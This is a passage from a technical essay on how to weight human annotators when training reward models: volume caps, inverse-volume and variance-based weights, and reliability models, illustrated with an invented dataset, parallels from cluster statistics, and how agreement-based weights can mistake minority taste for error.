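Capping an annotator's contribution can remove pairs that nobody else judged, so the loss depends on how many pairs were judged by several people. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs, two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair, so discarding one person's judgement leaves three. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that no two participants in PRISM rated the same item, so discarding a participant's comparison removes the pair from the dataset.

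The problem is most serious for small languages. In Aya, the volunteer project described earlier, one person wrote all the Zulu entries. If one annotator had made all 800 comparisons in some language, keeping a random 100 would discard seven eighths of the reward model's data on that language. Scaling would keep all 800 at one eighth of their weight. The effective number of comparisons in that language would still be 800, because they are all weighted equally, but they would have less influence on the model when they conflict with what it learns from other languages.

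When a language has only one annotator, a developer can apply the cap within each language and set each language's total weight separately. That annotator would keep full influence over the language without gaining any over the others. The language's effective number of annotators would still be 1 under any weighting, and only recruiting more speakers could raise it. PRISM has the same difficulty in countries where the platform had few eligible workers, with one participant from the Icelandic study and two from Luxembourg's. Exempting rare languages or subjects from a cap preserves coverage, but it also leaves one person's taste unchecked by other annotators.

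### Extra accounts

A cap on each account limits a person's contribution only if that person has one account. Someone who splits 800 comparisons evenly among eight accounts stays within a limit of 100 per account, and all 800 count in full. If one of the ten prolific annotators in the example did this, the fitted probability for the detailed answer would rise from 53% to 58%. If all ten did, it would return to 72%, the same as with no cap.

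Splitting accounts takes effort, so whether people do it depends largely on what they gain. A paid worker who is stopped at 100 comparisons can earn more by opening another account, unless the platform checks identities. A volunteer on a leaderboard has a reason to keep one account, because spreading points across several would lower their rank. Reducing prolific annotators' weights after collection gives them less reason to split accounts than turning them away does, since they can keep working and earning points. A developer could also prevent people from planning around the limit by announcing it after collection closes but before training starts.

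Stricter checks require more personal information. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that, in privacy-protecting statistics, an organisation that limits each person's contribution has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete and decide how they correspond to real people. Without lasting identifiers, compar:IA cannot apply a lasting cap. Chatbot Arena could cap votes from each network address, but addresses match people only roughly. For a public site, a rough cap based on accounts may be a reasonable compromise. It would limit enthusiasts who vote a lot, but it wouldn't stop someone determined to influence the reward model.

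## Weighting annotators by the inverse of their volume

Inverse-volume weighting gives each comparison from annotator i the weight w_i = 1/n_i, where n_i is the number of comparisons that annotator made, so every annotator's total weight is 1. Lowering a cap to the smallest volume in the dataset also gives every annotator the same total weight, but inverse-volume weighting doesn't require the developer to choose a limit.

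In the invented dataset, weighting by inverse volume cuts the prolific group's influence share from 80% to 9%. The fitted probability for the detailed answer falls from 72% to about 44%, and the reward gap shifts from 0.94 in favour of detail to 0.26 in favour of terseness. The comparisons are the same, but the reward model now estimates a different average.

### The average comparison and the average contributor

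Both percentages describe the data correctly. A comparison picked at random from the 10,000 has a 72% chance of favouring the detailed answer. If someone instead picks one of the 110 contributors at random, and then one of that person's comparisons, the chance is 44%. The difference between the two averages is

average over comparisons − average over contributors = Cov(n_i, p_i) / n̄,

where p_i is the proportion of annotator i's comparisons that the detailed answer won and n̄ is the mean volume. The covariance, Cov(n_i, p_i), measures how far people with high volumes also tend to have high values of p_i. Here it is 25.8 and the mean volume is 90.9, which gives 0.284, or 28 percentage points.

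The two averages agree only when the covariance between volume and taste is zero. They agree even if volumes are very unequal and tastes vary widely, as long as busy and occasional annotators have the same tastes on average. The averages may therefore agree on some subjects, such as whether code runs, but differ on others, such as answer length.

In their survey of social choice, Halpern and colleagues define the preference for one answer over another as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it. However, their training loss sums over comparisons, so annotators who contribute more comparisons have more influence. Inverse-volume weights make the loss consistent with the definition, at least for the people who contributed.

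There is also a case for targeting the average comparison. On a public site where visitors write their own prompts, someone who votes 800 times may also use assistants far more than someone who votes 20 times. A developer who wants to satisfy the typical request, rather than the typical person, could reasonably give that visitor more weight. This argument is weaker for paid annotators, whose volume depends on how much work they accept. Liu and colleagues consider choosing the target, rather than fitting a richer model, the central statistical challenge when annotators differ.

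### Informative cluster size

Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem. They call a group of related observations, such as one patient's teeth or one hospital's patients, a cluster. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014) point out in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* that in dental studies, patients with fewer teeth tend to have teeth in worse condition. Suppose one patient has 28 teeth, 7 of them decayed, and another has 4 teeth, 3 of them decayed. Overall, 31% of the teeth are decayed, but the average patient has decay in 50% of their teeth.

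Cluster size is informative when the expected outcome for a randomly chosen member of a cluster depends on the cluster's size. In preference data, each annotator is a cluster and their comparisons are its members. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, distinguish two targets that generally differ when cluster size is informative. One describes all members, so large clusters count for more, and the other describes a typical member of a typical cluster. They note that either may be of interest.

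*Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024) treats how to weight the data as a choice to make before analysing a trial that assigns whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. It reanalyses one such trial and finds odds ratios from 1.38 (p = 0.17) to 1.83 (p = 0.03), depending on the quantity being estimated. Of these two results, only the higher is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The quantities also differed in whether outcomes were combined before or after comparing treatments, so weighting may explain only part of the range.

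*CRT-Estimands Framework*, a set of consensus guidelines for cluster-randomized trials, describes weighting individuals equally as one option and weighting clusters equally as another. When the clusters are hospitals, weighting them equally makes a patient in a small hospital count for more than one in a large hospital, which needs a special reason. The ethical argument changes when the clusters are annotators, because weighting them equally gives every person the same say.

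"The average contributor" can mean the average of people's choice probabilities or the average of their individual reward gaps, and the two can favour different answers. Suppose the prolific annotators chose the detailed answer 99% of the time instead of 80%. The average probability of choosing it across contributors would be 45%, which favours the terse answer. But 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, so the average of the 110 individual gaps would be about 0.05 in favour of the detailed answer. Inverse-volume weighting of the ordinary loss averages the probabilities. Averaging the gaps would require estimating each person's gap and would give strongly consistent people more influence.

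A developer can check whether the choice matters by training one reward model with equal comparison weights and another with inverse-volume weights. Seaman and colleagues describe a formal test of whether the weighted and unweighted fits estimate the same quantity. The developer can estimate how much of the difference is due to chance by resampling whole annotators, because one person's comparisons are not independent evidence about how people's tastes vary. With a small dataset, this comparison may miss a real difference.

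### Drawing one comparison per person

Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, introduced a method that makes the idea easy to picture. *Multiple outputation*, a later paper that extends it to other kinds of analysis, sets out the steps, which for preference data would be:

1. Draw one comparison at random from each annotator.
2. Fit the model to this small dataset, in which nobody appears twice.
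3. Repeat many times with new draws.
4. Average the estimates.

In the invented dataset, each draw contains 110 comparisons, and the estimate from one draw has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Much of this error comes from which comparisons are drawn. Averaging over many draws removes that part and leaves an error of about 1 point, due to noise in the annotators' original choices. *Multiple outputation* estimates the remaining variance by taking the average variance of the single-draw estimates and subtracting the variance among them.

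A comparison from annotator i has a 1/n_i chance of appearing in any one draw, so over many draws its average contribution to the loss is the same as if it were weighted by 1/n_i. Seaman and colleagues explain that when there are many clusters, weighting each cluster's contribution by the inverse of its size gives an estimate equivalent to that from resampling, with much less computation.

The weighted version is the practical one for reward models. Training a large model on 110 comparisons would achieve little, and averaging the parameters of many such models would make no sense. A developer can instead multiply the loss of each comparison by 1/n_i, or sample the training data by picking an annotator at random and then one of that person's comparisons.

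Selecting annotators at random repeats some comparisons much more often than others. In a run of 11,000 draws, each of the 110 people would be selected about 100 times. Each comparison from an occasional annotator would appear about five times, while most of those from prolific annotators would not appear at all. A large reward model may start to memorise the repeated comparisons, so the developer should test it on comparisons from people left out of the training data.

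In *Within-cluster resampling for multilevel models under informative cluster size*, Lee, Kim and Skinner (2019) draw a fixed number of observations from each cluster to fit models that also estimate how clusters differ. For preference data, drawing two or more comparisons per person would help separate differences in taste from noise, which is impossible with only one.

### When people judge different subjects

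Inverse-volume weighting gives every annotator the same total weight, but it can give them unequal weight on a particular subject. Suppose two annotators each judge 20 medical comparisons, and one of them also judges 780 comparisons about everyday matters. Each of that annotator's comparisons gets a weight of 1/800, while each of the other's gets 1/20. The annotator who judged only medical comparisons therefore has 40 times the other's influence on medicine, although both did the same amount of medical work.

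An annotator's volume can also seem to affect their preferences when prolific and occasional annotators judge different mixes of subjects. If prolific annotators mostly judge code and occasional ones mostly judge conversation, a preference for detail in code may come from the subject, the people or both.

Seaman and colleagues review a method that handles this by counting only the members of a cluster that share a category. For preference data, n_i would become the number of comparisons that annotator i made on the same subject. Both people in the example would then have a weight of 1/20 on each medical comparison, and the busier person would have 1/780 on each everyday comparison. The original method requires every cluster to include every category. Few annotators cover every subject, so the result for medicine would describe only the people who judged medical answers. Annotators would also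 gain total weight by judging more subjects, unless the developer limited their total separately.

### The cost in effective comparisons

Unequal weights lose information when everyone has the same tastes. For an average of independent observations, Seaman and colleagues give the relative efficiency of inverse-size weighting as approximately

1 / (average of n_i × average of 1/n_i).

In the invented dataset this is 1/(90.9 × 0.0456), or about 0.241. The 10,000 comparisons therefore carry as much information about a shared preference as 2,414 equally weighted comparisons. Most of the loss comes from the prolific group, whose 8,000 comparisons now get only 9% of the total weight.

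Inverse-volume weighting loses much more precision when some annotators make very few comparisons. Suppose 100 visitors join the 110 annotators and make one comparison each, choosing at random. They supply about 1% of the comparisons but hold 48% of the total weight. The fitted probability for the detailed answer rises only from 44% to 47%, because random choices pull it towards 50%, but the effective number of comparisons falls from 2,414 to 420. Inverse-volume weighting would therefore produce very noisy estimates on a site like Chatbot Arena.

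An annotator who makes one careless comparison has as much total weight as one who makes 800 careful ones. People also answer questions on which they have no real opinion, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* is especially likely when annotators have to judge unfamiliar or value-laden matters. A developer could drop everyone below a minimum volume, say five comparisons, but that would exclude some of the occasional contributors whom the weighting was meant to protect.

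Inverse-volume weighting also gives more influence to people who open extra accounts. A person who opened 110 accounts and made one comparison from each would have as much total weight as the 110 original annotators combined. If every comparison counted equally, those 110 comparisons would make up only about 1% of the total. The method is therefore risky on public sites that cannot check identities.

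The calculation changes if people have different tastes and the developer wants to learn about a larger population that the annotators were randomly sampled from. More comparisons from one person then provide more information about that person but little about everyone else. Seaman and colleagues note that inverse-size weighting can be much less efficient when cluster sizes vary widely, unless observations from the same cluster are strongly correlated.

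Suppose individual preferences for detail vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, unrelated to volume, and each label has the largest possible noise. Weighting every comparison equally would estimate the population's average with a standard error of about 5.1 points, while inverse-volume weighting would reduce it to about 2.2. If everybody had the same preference, the errors would be 0.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. In this dataset, inverse-volume weighting is more precise once the standard deviation of individual preferences reaches about 4 points. The figure of 2,414 therefore measures the loss of precision from inverse-volume weighting only when people agree.

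### Compromises

One way to soften the weighting is to use a power of the volume:

w_i = n_i^(−a), which gives each person a total weight of n_i^(1−a).

Setting a = 0 weights every comparison equally, and a = 1 weights every annotator equally. With a = ½, an annotator's total weight is proportional to the square root of their volume, so someone who makes four times as many comparisons has twice the influence. In the example, a prolific annotator then outweighs an occasional one by 6.3 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. The prolific group holds about 39% of the weight, and the detailed answer gets 55%.

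The data don't show that the square root is the right exponent, though it is convenient. The preferred answer changes at a ≈ 0.67, so a developer would reward detail by choosing ½ but terseness by choosing ¾.

A more principled compromise starts from how well each person's comparisons reveal the average taste of a population. Let t be the variance of taste between people, and s the variance of the noise in one label. If annotator i is a random member of that population, their observed preference differs from the population average with variance t + s/n_i. More comparisons shrink s/n_i, but they cannot shrink t, because one person remains one person. The most precise average gives each annotator a total weight proportional to the inverse of this variance:

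total weight of annotator i ∝ 1 / (t + s/n_i).

Weighting by inverse volume gives every annotator the same total weight, so each comparison from annotator i, who made n_i comparisons, gets 1/n_i of that total. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome and a small number of clusters* gives a formula for trials in which the variance of a cluster's result is the variance between clusters plus a noise term that shrinks as the cluster grows. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* calls equal cluster weights "quite naive" when cluster sizes vary, because they ignore how precise each cluster's estimate is.

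For a choice between two answers, s is at most 0.25. If t = 0.04, meaning preferences vary by about 20 percentage points between people, a prolific annotator outweighs an occasional one by only 1.3 to 1. If t = 0.0025, or about 5 percentage points, the ratio is 5.3 to 1. When everyone agrees, t is zero and the ratio returns to 40 to 1.

| Weighting | Prolific group's influence share | Probability for the detailed answer | Effective number of annotators | Effective number of comparisons |
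|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison equal | 80% | 72% | 15.5 | 10,000 |
| Power law, a = ¼ | 61% | 65% | 26 | 8,222 |
| Power law, a = ½ | 39% | 55% | 53 | 4,845 |
| Power law, a = ¾ | 20% | 48% | 96 | 3,084 |
| Variance-based, t = 0.0025 | 35% | 54% | 61 | 4,390 |
| Variance-based, t = 0.04 | 12% | 45% | 109 | 2,544 |
| Every person equal | 9% | 44% | 110 | 2,414 |

Variance-based weighting acts as a soft cap. Multiplying the formula by s and writing K = s/t gives a total weight of

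n_i K / (n_i + K).

When n_i is much smaller than K, the total weight is close to n_i, so each comparison counts almost in full. As n_i grows, the total approaches K but never exceeds it. With t = 0.0025, K is 100, so 20 comparisons count as about 17 and 800 count as about 89. A hard cap of 100 would give 20 and 100, which leads to almost the same fitted probability. The soft version has no sudden cutoff, and its limit is based on an estimate of how much people differ rather than on a round number.

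The estimate of t can vary by subject. On questions with a correct answer, people may differ little apart from mistakes, which would make t small and give every comparison nearly equal weight. On tone or politics, t may be large, which would give every person nearly equal total weight. Estimating t requires several comparisons from many people on similar choices, and a small subject may not provide them. The same balance between taste and noise determines how strongly some models shrink individual estimates toward the average.

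Variance-based weights still give a biased result when taste correlates with volume. The formula assumes that prolific and occasional annotators come from the same distribution of tastes, so it gives prolific annotators more weight for their precision even if their tastes differ systematically from everyone else's. In the invented dataset, the true variance between the 110 people, t, is about 0.013. With that value and s = 0.25, a prolific annotator outweighs an occasional one by 1.9 to 1, and the detailed answer gets 46%, almost 3 points above the contributors' average. If a developer underestimated t as 0.0025, the result would be about 10 points too high.

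Recruiting more people with the same mix of volumes and tastes would not remove this bias. Collecting many more comparisons from every existing annotator would gradually remove it, because s/n_i would become small for everyone and the weights would even out. Seaman and colleagues warn about a related method that uses assumed correlations within clusters to improve precision, because when cluster size is informative, the method generally estimates neither the average over all members nor the average for typical members. Variance-based weights therefore suit developers who have checked that volume and taste are unrelated, or who accept some bias in return for less noise.

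### People who never contributed

Weighting contributors equally does not represent people who never contributed. In their review of observed clusters, Seaman and colleagues note that clusters with no observed members play no part in either average. Weighting by 1/n_i cannot correct this, because a person with n_i = 0 has no comparisons to weight.

In the invented dataset, the two groups prefer the detailed answer at rates of 40% and 80%, so any non-negative weights that depend only on volume will give it a share between those figures. If only 25% of the assistant's eventual users preferred detail, no such weighting could produce that figure. Most survey respondents at OpenAssistant were young men, so weighting each volunteer equally would probably still have given young men most of the influence.

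Occasional contributors are plausibly more like non-contributors than prolific contributors are, though preference comparisons alone cannot confirm this. If they are, inverse-volume weighting would reduce the bias. A developer who knows the ages, countries or other traits of both contributors and users could also weight groups of contributors to match the users. This works only if the contributors in each group have roughly the same preferences as the users in that group, and it cannot represent a group with no contributors.

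### Population-proportional answers

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to make an assistant give each answer about as often as people in a population prefer it. If 51% prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, reward maximisation without a penalty for changing the assistant's behaviour always produces the slightly more popular answer.

The method needs no information about which group an annotator belongs to. People whose favourite is answer y choose it over every rival, so their share of the population cannot exceed u(y), y's lowest win rate against any rival. The assistant then produces each answer y with probability u(y) divided by the sum of these upper limits over all answers.

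The upper limits are necessary because comparisons don't fully reveal the shares. Kim and colleagues show that two populations can have different favourites but the same win rates for every pair of answers. Their measure of proportionality also counts only each person's favourite, so it ignores a compromise that everybody would accept as second best.

A test on film recommendations used the rankings that 1,297 people gave to 20 films. Standard reward maximisation chose films that people preferred to a random film about 78% of the time, but left at least one group's favourite with no chance of being recommended. The proportional method lowered that rate to about 60% and gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share, averaged over repeated runs. An adjustable setting allows results between these extremes.

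The gains were less consistent when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters. For preferences about style, the lowest share any group received, relative to its size, was 0.50 with the most proportional setting and 0.38 with DPO, a common method that trains an assistant directly on comparisons. For preferences about expertise, the figures were 0.14 and 0.13. Another language model supplied the comparisons and classified the answers. The researchers describe the results as initial evidence.

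The method does not correct for unequal volume, because it assumes comparisons are independent random draws from the population. In the earlier example with three answers, prolific annotators favour the detailed one and occasional annotators favour the medium one. If the prolific group supplies 80% of the comparisons, the upper limits are 0.8 for detailed, 0.2 for medium and 0 for terse. The assistant would give the detailed answer 80% of the time, although only 9% of the people favour it. If the developer calculated the win rates with inverse-volume weights, the assistant would give the detailed answer 9% of the time and the medium answer 91%.

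## Weighting annotators by estimated quality

Quality weighting sets each annotator's influence according to their estimated reliability, which caps and inverse-volume weights don't take into account.

### From accuracy to weight

For questions with a right answer, the best weights follow from probability theory. Suppose annotator i is right with probability q_i, people err independently, and answers A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand. Each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by q_i/(1 − q_i), and each vote for B divides them by that voter's factor. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum in which each vote has the weight

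w_i = log(q_i / (1 − q_i)).

An annotator who is right 85% of the time gets a weight of 1.73, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 85% annotator narrowly outweighs two 70% annotators who agree. An annotator who guesses gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

The derivation covers votes on a single question, so using these log-odds weights in a reward model's training loss is a convenient extension that hasn't been proven optimal. A developer would also have to set negative weights to zero, because they could let the loss fall without limit.

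Suppose that, on factual questions, the 10 prolific annotators in the invented dataset are right 85% of the time and the 100 occasional annotators 70%. These figures are assumptions, since volume need not predict accuracy. A developer can apply the log-odds weight to each comparison, or divide it by n_i so that a person's total weight depends only on quality:

| Weighting | Prolific group's influence share | Probability for the detailed answer | Effective number of annotators |
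|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison equal | 80% | 72% | 15.5 |
| Log-odds per comparison | 89% | 76% | 12.6 |
| Every person equal | 9% | 44% | 110 |
| Log-odds per person | 17% | 47% | 102 |

Applying the quality weight to each comparison multiplies the advantage prolific annotators already had from their volume. Applying it to each person instead nearly doubles the prolific annotators' share of influence compared with weighting everyone equally, but the terse answer still gets the higher reward. A developer who wants influence to depend on reliability, regardless of volume, needs the per-person version.

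### Measuring reliability

Developers can mix in questions with known answers and record how often each annotator gets them right. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default approach on many crowdsourcing platforms, but notes that such questions are often unavailable and can be costly. They are especially hard to use with occasional annotators. Twenty test questions would double the workload of someone who makes only 20 comparisons. If that person got 70% right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, which corresponds to weights from 0 to 2.2. A perfect score would give an infinite weight, so the developer would also need to set a maximum.

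Most preference comparisons have no agreed answer, so companies often ask an expert to check a sample of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how many checks this takes. In their model, an annotator judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful annotator prefers answer A with probability p and the expert prefers it with probability p_e, the two agree with probability

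½ + 2η(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

When p and p_e are both 95%, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90% of the time and someone who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so a few checks are enough to distinguish them. When both are 60%, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time. In three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, most pairs were close calls, and even an ideal test would have needed roughly 100 to 500 checks per annotator. The fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, needed far fewer.

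Expert checks can also penalise annotators whose taste differs from the expert's. If an annotator prefers detailed answers 20% of the time and the expert prefers them 80% of the time, judging carefully lowers the annotator's agreement with the expert to 32%, below the 50% they would get by choosing at random.

To avoid this, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving annotators some of the same questions twice, which they call self-consistency monitoring. The probability of making the same choice both times is

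½ + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ is the probability that even a careful annotator ends up guessing. If someone repeats 90% of their choices and δ is 0.1, the estimate of η is 0.89. Nobody else's preferences appear in the formula, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can score as well as anyone else. The researchers calculated that, over a wide range of sample sizes, this method would make fewer errors than even an ideal expert check, especially when most pairs were close calls. The calculation used assumed values of δ rather than repeated judgements from real annotators.

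Neither test questions nor repeats suit ordinary chatbot users, because a platform doesn't control what they ask and can't require them to judge a pair twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate these users' attentiveness from their agreement with other people. Each user compares answers from two different models. If the whole population would prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

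½ + η(μ − ½).

When μ is 74%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, and someone who clicks at random chooses it 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness, η, and the developer drops the least attentive users before training.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Keeping only the 80% who appeared most attentive raised the trained assistant's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points in four settings. Filtering didn't change the win rate when both answers came from the same model (μ = 50%), because attentive users and random clickers then favour each side equally often. A single reward model made the choices for all the attentive users, so the simulations couldn't show how the filter would treat careful people who disagree.

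### Estimating rewards and reliability together

Some models estimate the rewards and each annotator's reliability from the same comparisons, without test questions. One of the best known, Crowd-BT, dates from 2013 and adds one parameter per annotator to the Bradley-Terry model. Shejole and colleagues give its formula as

P(A preferred to B by annotator i) = β_i σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − β_i) σ(r_B − r_A).

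An annotator with β_i = 1 follows the shared rewards as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, one with β_i = ½ chooses at random, and one with β_i = 0 follows the rewards in reverse.

Shejole and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, which places the reliability parameter inside the function:

P(A preferred to B by annotator i) = σ(β_i (r_A − r_B)).

Here β_i ranges from −1 to 1. A value of 1 again gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, 0 means random guessing, and −1 describes an adversary who reverses every preference. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, annotators with β_i of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1 choose A 88%, 73%, 50% and 12% of the time.

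The models' predictions differ for easy pairs. With a reward gap of 10, a Boltzmann-rational annotator with β_i = 0.5 chooses the better answer 99% of the time, so low reliability mainly affects close calls. A Crowd-BT annotator with β_i = 0.9 still chooses the worse answer 10% of the time, which fits people who occasionally click the wrong button.

Estimating everything at once is difficult, because the rewards depend on whom the model trusts, and trust depends on the rewards. The algorithm of Shejole and colleagues alternates between them. For comparison j, let d_j be the current reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The estimation works as follows:

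1. Set every reward to zero and give every annotator the same positive reliability, 0.8 in their implementation.
2. For each comparison, calculate z_j = β_i d_j and κ_j = tanh(z_j/2) / (2z_j). When z_j is zero, κ_j is ¼, and it shrinks as z_j moves away from zero.
3. Keep the reliabilities fixed and update the rewards by solving a set of linear equations. Each comparison pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, in proportion to β_i.
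4. Keep the rewards fixed and update each annotator's reliability with β_i = Σ_j d_j / (2 Σ_j κ_j d_j²), where the sums run over that annotator's comparisons.
5. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

The numbers κ_j come from Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which turns the logistic function into a quadratic expression so that steps 3 and 4 have exact solutions. Doubling every reward and halving every reliability would leave the predictions unchanged, so the algorithm fixes the spread of the rewards. It also centres them on zero.

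Step 3 gives no weight to comparisons from annotators with zero reliability and reverses those from annotators with negative reliability. Step 4 gives an annotator a positive reliability if the answers they choose usually have higher rewards than the ones they reject. Reliability therefore measures agreement with the current rewards, which come from the pooled comparisons.

Shejole and colleagues show that the fit improves with every pass, though it may not reach the best possible solution. Their guarantee that each pass comes close to its own best solution assumes that the annotator for each comparison is drawn uniformly at random, so it does not cover datasets in which a few people supply most of the comparisons.

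### Results on tasks with right answers

Shejole and colleagues tested several models on two sets of comparisons. Crowdworkers chose the older of two faces in one set and the harder of two reading passages in the other. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs that the fitted rewards rank correctly.

| | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
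| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modelling reliability added only 0.2 percentage points on face ages. That dataset already excluded people who failed on obvious pairs with large age gaps, so there was probably little careless work left to find. The gain on reading difficulty was larger, at 1.6 points for the Boltzmann-rational model and 2 for Crowd-BT.

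The differences became much larger when the researchers added artificial spammers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately reversed their answers. At the highest level, spammers made up 44.4% of annotators. Plain Bradley-Terry's rankings became substantially worse, while the Boltzmann-rational model was consistently among the best methods. Each spammer had the same expected number of comparisons as an original worker, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one spammer supplies a large part of the dataset.

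Reliability models can also be less accurate than plain Bradley-Terry. This happened in simulations with 500 annotators and no adversaries when each person had made only a few comparisons, because there was too little data to estimate an extra parameter for everyone.

Both tasks took their right answers from real-world measures, namely people's actual ages and the passages' standardised reading levels, so an annotator who picks the younger face has made a mistake. But an annotator who prefers a terse answer to a detailed one may simply like terse answers, and the same formulas can treat that preference as a mistake.

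### When dissent looks like error

Suppose that step 3 first gives the detailed answer a reward one point higher than the terse answer in the invented dataset. The exact figure from a starting reliability of 0.8 would be 1.1. Each choice of the detailed answer then has d_j = 1, and each choice of the terse answer has d_j = −1. With κ_j at about ¼, an annotator who chooses the detailed answer with probability p gets

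β_i = n_i(2p − 1) / (2 × n_i/4) = 2(2p − 1).

Prolific annotators, with p = 80%, get a reliability of 1.2, slightly above the model's intended maximum. Occasional annotators, with p = 40%, get −0.4. The algorithm has classified 100 of the 110 people as adversaries merely for preferring terse answers more often than not.

In the next update, occasional annotators' votes count in reverse because their reliability is negative. They chose the terse answer 1,200 times and the detailed answer 800 times, so their votes become evidence for the detailed answer. The reversed votes supply only about 3% of the total push toward detail. The main effect is therefore to remove these annotators' net vote against the detailed answer, which plain Bradley-Terry at least counts.

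The model also appears to fit the data better after this mistake. It can predict that prolific annotators usually choose detail and occasional ones usually choose terseness, whereas plain Bradley-Terry predicts a 72% chance of choosing detail for everyone. But it would fit equally well if every reward and reliability changed sign, making the occasional annotators reliable and the prolific ones adversarial, so the comparisons alone can't show which group is right. The algorithm favors the prolific group because it starts by giving everyone the same positive reliability. The first rewards therefore follow the pooled comparisons, 80% of which came from ten people.

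Cai and Li's filter has the same problem. The occasional annotators choose the detailed answer less often than someone clicking at random would. If μ comes from the pooled 72%, their best-fitting attentiveness is therefore zero, and the developer would remove all of them.

The invented dataset is extreme because every comparison involves the same difference in style. Suppose instead that half the comparisons concerned facts, on which everyone agreed with the fitted rewards 85% of the time, and the other half concerned style as before. If every reward gap were one point, occasional annotators would get a reliability of 0.5 and prolific ones 1.3. Occasional annotators' votes would count in the right direction, but each would have less than two fifths of the influence of a prolific annotator's vote. This would be true even on facts, where both groups are equally accurate, because each annotator's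 single reliability number also reflects the groups' different tastes in style.

Real preference data contains a lot of disagreement about taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity or unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

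These percentages come from small samples, and one disagreement can have several causes. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that an annotator who often disagrees with others is careless. Zhang and colleagues also note that errors can be hard to spot and that people may differ over how much an error matters, so some disagreements are partly about accuracy and partly about taste.

Some estimates of quality also depend on how many comparisons an annotator has made. In practice, Shejole and colleagues add a constant to the denominator of the reliability formula so that estimates based on few comparisons don't become extreme. With their default setting and the reward gap of one point used above, someone who agrees with the fitted rewards 80% of the time gets a reliability of 1.19 after 800 comparisons but only 1.0 after 20. The adjustment is statistically sensible, but if two annotators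 agree with the fitted rewards equally often, it gives the more prolific one more influence per comparison.

### Weights that reinforce themselves

Agreement-based weights can reinforce themselves. Suppose that after every round, a project multiplies each annotator's weight by how often that person chose the answer with the higher reward. In the invented dataset, the prolific group chooses that answer twice as often as the occasional group, so the ratio of their total weights doubles each round. The prolific group's share of influence rises from 80% to 89%, then 94%, then 97%, even though nobody has supplied new comparisons or become a better judge.

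The effect can spread to later data collection. A project that invites back annotators with high agreement will collect more comparisons from people who share the current majority's taste. Their measured agreement will then rise further, because they make up more of the group they are compared against.

A rule that adds and subtracts fixed amounts can fail in the opposite way, by hardly distinguishing between annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) evaluated such a rule for sorting products into categories for price statistics. Each annotator's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when they agree with the weighted majority and falls by 0.1 when they disagree, within limits of 0 and 2. The weight of anyone who agrees more than half the time therefore tends to drift toward 2, whether they agree 60% or 95% of the time.

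Beskorovainyi simulated 12 annotators: five experts, five mediocre annotators and two bad ones who were wrong at least half the time. With three votes per item, the median final weight was 2.0 for both the experts and the mediocre annotators, and 1.9 for the bad ones. The weighted vote was no more accurate than a simple majority. With seven votes per item, the bad annotators' median weight fell to 0.4, and the weighted vote was about 2 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority. Beskorovainyi suggests that the bad annotators kept their weight with three votes because each annotator's own vote was a third of the result they were judged against.

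In the invented dataset, the occasional annotators are a sincere minority, but agreement scores would make them look less reliable than someone flipping a coin. If three randomly chosen comparisons decided each prompt, an occasional annotator would agree with the majority about 66% of the time, despite usually preferring the opposite style, while the coin flipper would agree 70% of the time. Scoring people against a single vote by someone else removes the effect of their own vote, but it lowers the occasional annotators' agreement to 46%, against 50% for the coin flipper.

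Where accurate labels matter, Beskorovainyi recommends a method such as Dawid-Skene, which estimates each person's error rates and the true labels together, or at least log-odds weights, which do not pile up at a fixed maximum. In the simulation, Dawid-Skene was 6 to 7 points more accurate than a simple majority. But the simulation assumed that every item had a true label. On matters of taste, a better estimate of each person's agreement with the majority would only identify dissenters more precisely.

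### Possible remedies

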